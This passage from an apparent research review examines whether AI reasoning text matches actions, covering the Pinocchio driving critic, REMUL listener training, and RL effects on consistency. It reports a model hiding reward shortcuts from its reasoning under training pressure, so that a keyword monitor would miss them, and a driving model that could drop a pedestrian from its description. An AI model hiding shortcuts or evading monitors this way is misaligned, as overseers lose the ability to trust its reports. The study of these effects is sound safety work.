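Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled Pinocchio's training data. On 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio, a model with 4 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent pairs and on inconsistent pairs) of 87%.

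For each pair $(u,v)$, the critic estimates a probability $c(u,v)$ that the two parts are consistent. The driving model's reward is

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \log c(u,v) + r_{\text{format}},$$

where the last term rewards the right text format. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum of logarithms is −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.1, the sum is −2.72. Because the terms have equal weight, that one contradiction costs as much reward as 2.2 metres of ADE.

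#### More agreement, slightly worse paths

The researchers trained on about 100,000 American scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones:

| Reward used in training | ADE | All five checks passed | Description fits scene | Path fits decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Path error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning, graded by a model | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
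| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

Pinocchio raised what the paper calls faithfulness by 4 percentage points compared with the reward based on reference reasoning, and by 18 points compared with the reward for path error alone. The paper says average displacement error (ADE) rose by about 5%, but the errors it reports work out to increases of 3.7% in Germany and 3.0% on a similar American test.

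The faithfulness score measures only consistency, and even on that measure the result is mixed. Pinocchio's advantage over the reference-reasoning reward came from the checks that involve the path, but its descriptions matched the scene less often (69.2% versus 76.9%). Gemini also graded the final results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts.

Two other rewards in the study targeted the path's dependence on the text more directly. One rewarded text that made the action easier to predict, but consistency was only 25.0%, below that of the imitation-only model. The other, which swapped in stored reasoning during training, gave almost the same results as a reward based on path error alone. A consistency score can't show whether the swaps made the path rely more on the text.

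In *Why2Speak*, rewarding dependence also produced no clear improvement. *Commit2Drive* succeeded by training on several trajectories for the same scene, but it used short commands instead of free-form reasoning.

#### Rare hazards

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles to 66 German scenes. The strictest score required the model to recognise the hazard in its text and respond to it for that reason. The Pinocchio-trained model did so in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three). The claim that the Pinocchio-trained model was 1.6 times as responsive comes from this small sample.

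The paths alone give somewhat stronger evidence. The model trained with Pinocchio's reward produced a path that responded appropriately to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, compared with 24.2% for the model trained with the reward for path error. Both models started from the same imitation-trained version, so this comparison is fairer than the one with Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is still only about five scenes.

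### Text that another model can follow

When a separate policy has to interpret a language model's reasoning, the text must be intelligible to more than the model that wrote it. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a language model directly for this, using a method they call REMUL.

One model, the speaker, reasons its way to an answer. The researchers cut its reasoning at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and give each part to three other models, the listeners, along with the question. The listeners finish the reasoning and give their own answers. If $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_j^i$ is listener $i$'s answer after part $j$, the reward is

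$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[a_j^i = a],$$

so the speaker earns up to nine points. It can earn all nine for a wrong answer, as long as the listeners give the same one.

The researchers tested the results on logic puzzles and other reasoning problems. To measure faithfulness, they added a misleading or correct suggestion to each question and counted how often the model credited the suggestion when its answer changed. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the results for Qwen3-14B were:

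| Training | Accuracy | Credited the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% |

When a single reward combined listener agreement and correct answers, the model was less accurate and credited the suggestion less than the original model did. REMUL instead trains the speaker first on listener agreement and then on correct answers, with no loss applied to the reasoning text in the second stage. The gains were smaller when the researchers used fewer or less varied listeners.

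For control, the listener would be the separate policy. If several policies read half a paragraph about the crosswalk and all brake, the text may have conveyed the need to brake, or, if they also receive the camera images, they could have agreed without much help from the text. REMUL's listeners may likewise reach the speaker's answer without much help from the text, because they also receive the question. A better reward for control would subtract how often the policies choose the same action with no text.

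The listeners are also language models, with about 14 billion parameters, and can interpret far more than a small policy trained from scratch. REMUL is therefore evidence that training can make reasoning easier for other language models to follow, but it has not yet been tested with a control policy.

### How training pressure can make the text worse

Rewarding only correct answers can weaken the match between a model's written reasoning and its answers. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained a vision-language model to answer questions about images. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. As training continued, accuracy rose, but the answers generally became less consistent with the reasoning. The researchers call this a loss of faithfulness, though they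 say they measure only consistency.

Foutter and colleagues found the opposite in driving, where a reward based only on path error raised consistency from 27.7% to 43.4%, possibly because their imitation-trained model planned poorly, so a more accurate path would more often fit a sensible description. Zhao and colleagues also found that results varied greatly between random seeds, sometimes more than between sets of training data. Accuracy rewards can therefore reduce consistency, but don't always.

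Inconsistency is sometimes the better outcome. When Zhao and colleagues began models' reasoning with a false statement, the models that still answered correctly most often also wrote the most inconsistent text.

They then gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it, which restored agreement between the two. But when they also trained the model on a mixture of helpful and misleading captions, it learned to follow the helpful ones because that was an easy way to earn the full reward, without learning to tell which captions to trust.

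Putting training pressure directly on the written reasoning also risks making the model less likely to mention its shortcuts (ways of earning reward without doing the task properly). In one such training run, the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

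The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the written reasoning, the frequency of shortcut-related words in the reasoning stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease.

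If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have suggested a much larger improvement.

Google's result concerns shortcuts, not contradictions between what a driving model writes and what it does, but a critic that grades the model's text could create a similar incentive. If the model writes that a pedestrian is about to cross and the car doesn't slow down, the critic lowers its reward. The model can regain that reward by braking or by leaving the pedestrian out of its description. Pinocchio's first check should catch a false description of the scene, but it might pass a true sentence about the parked cars that omits the pedestrian.
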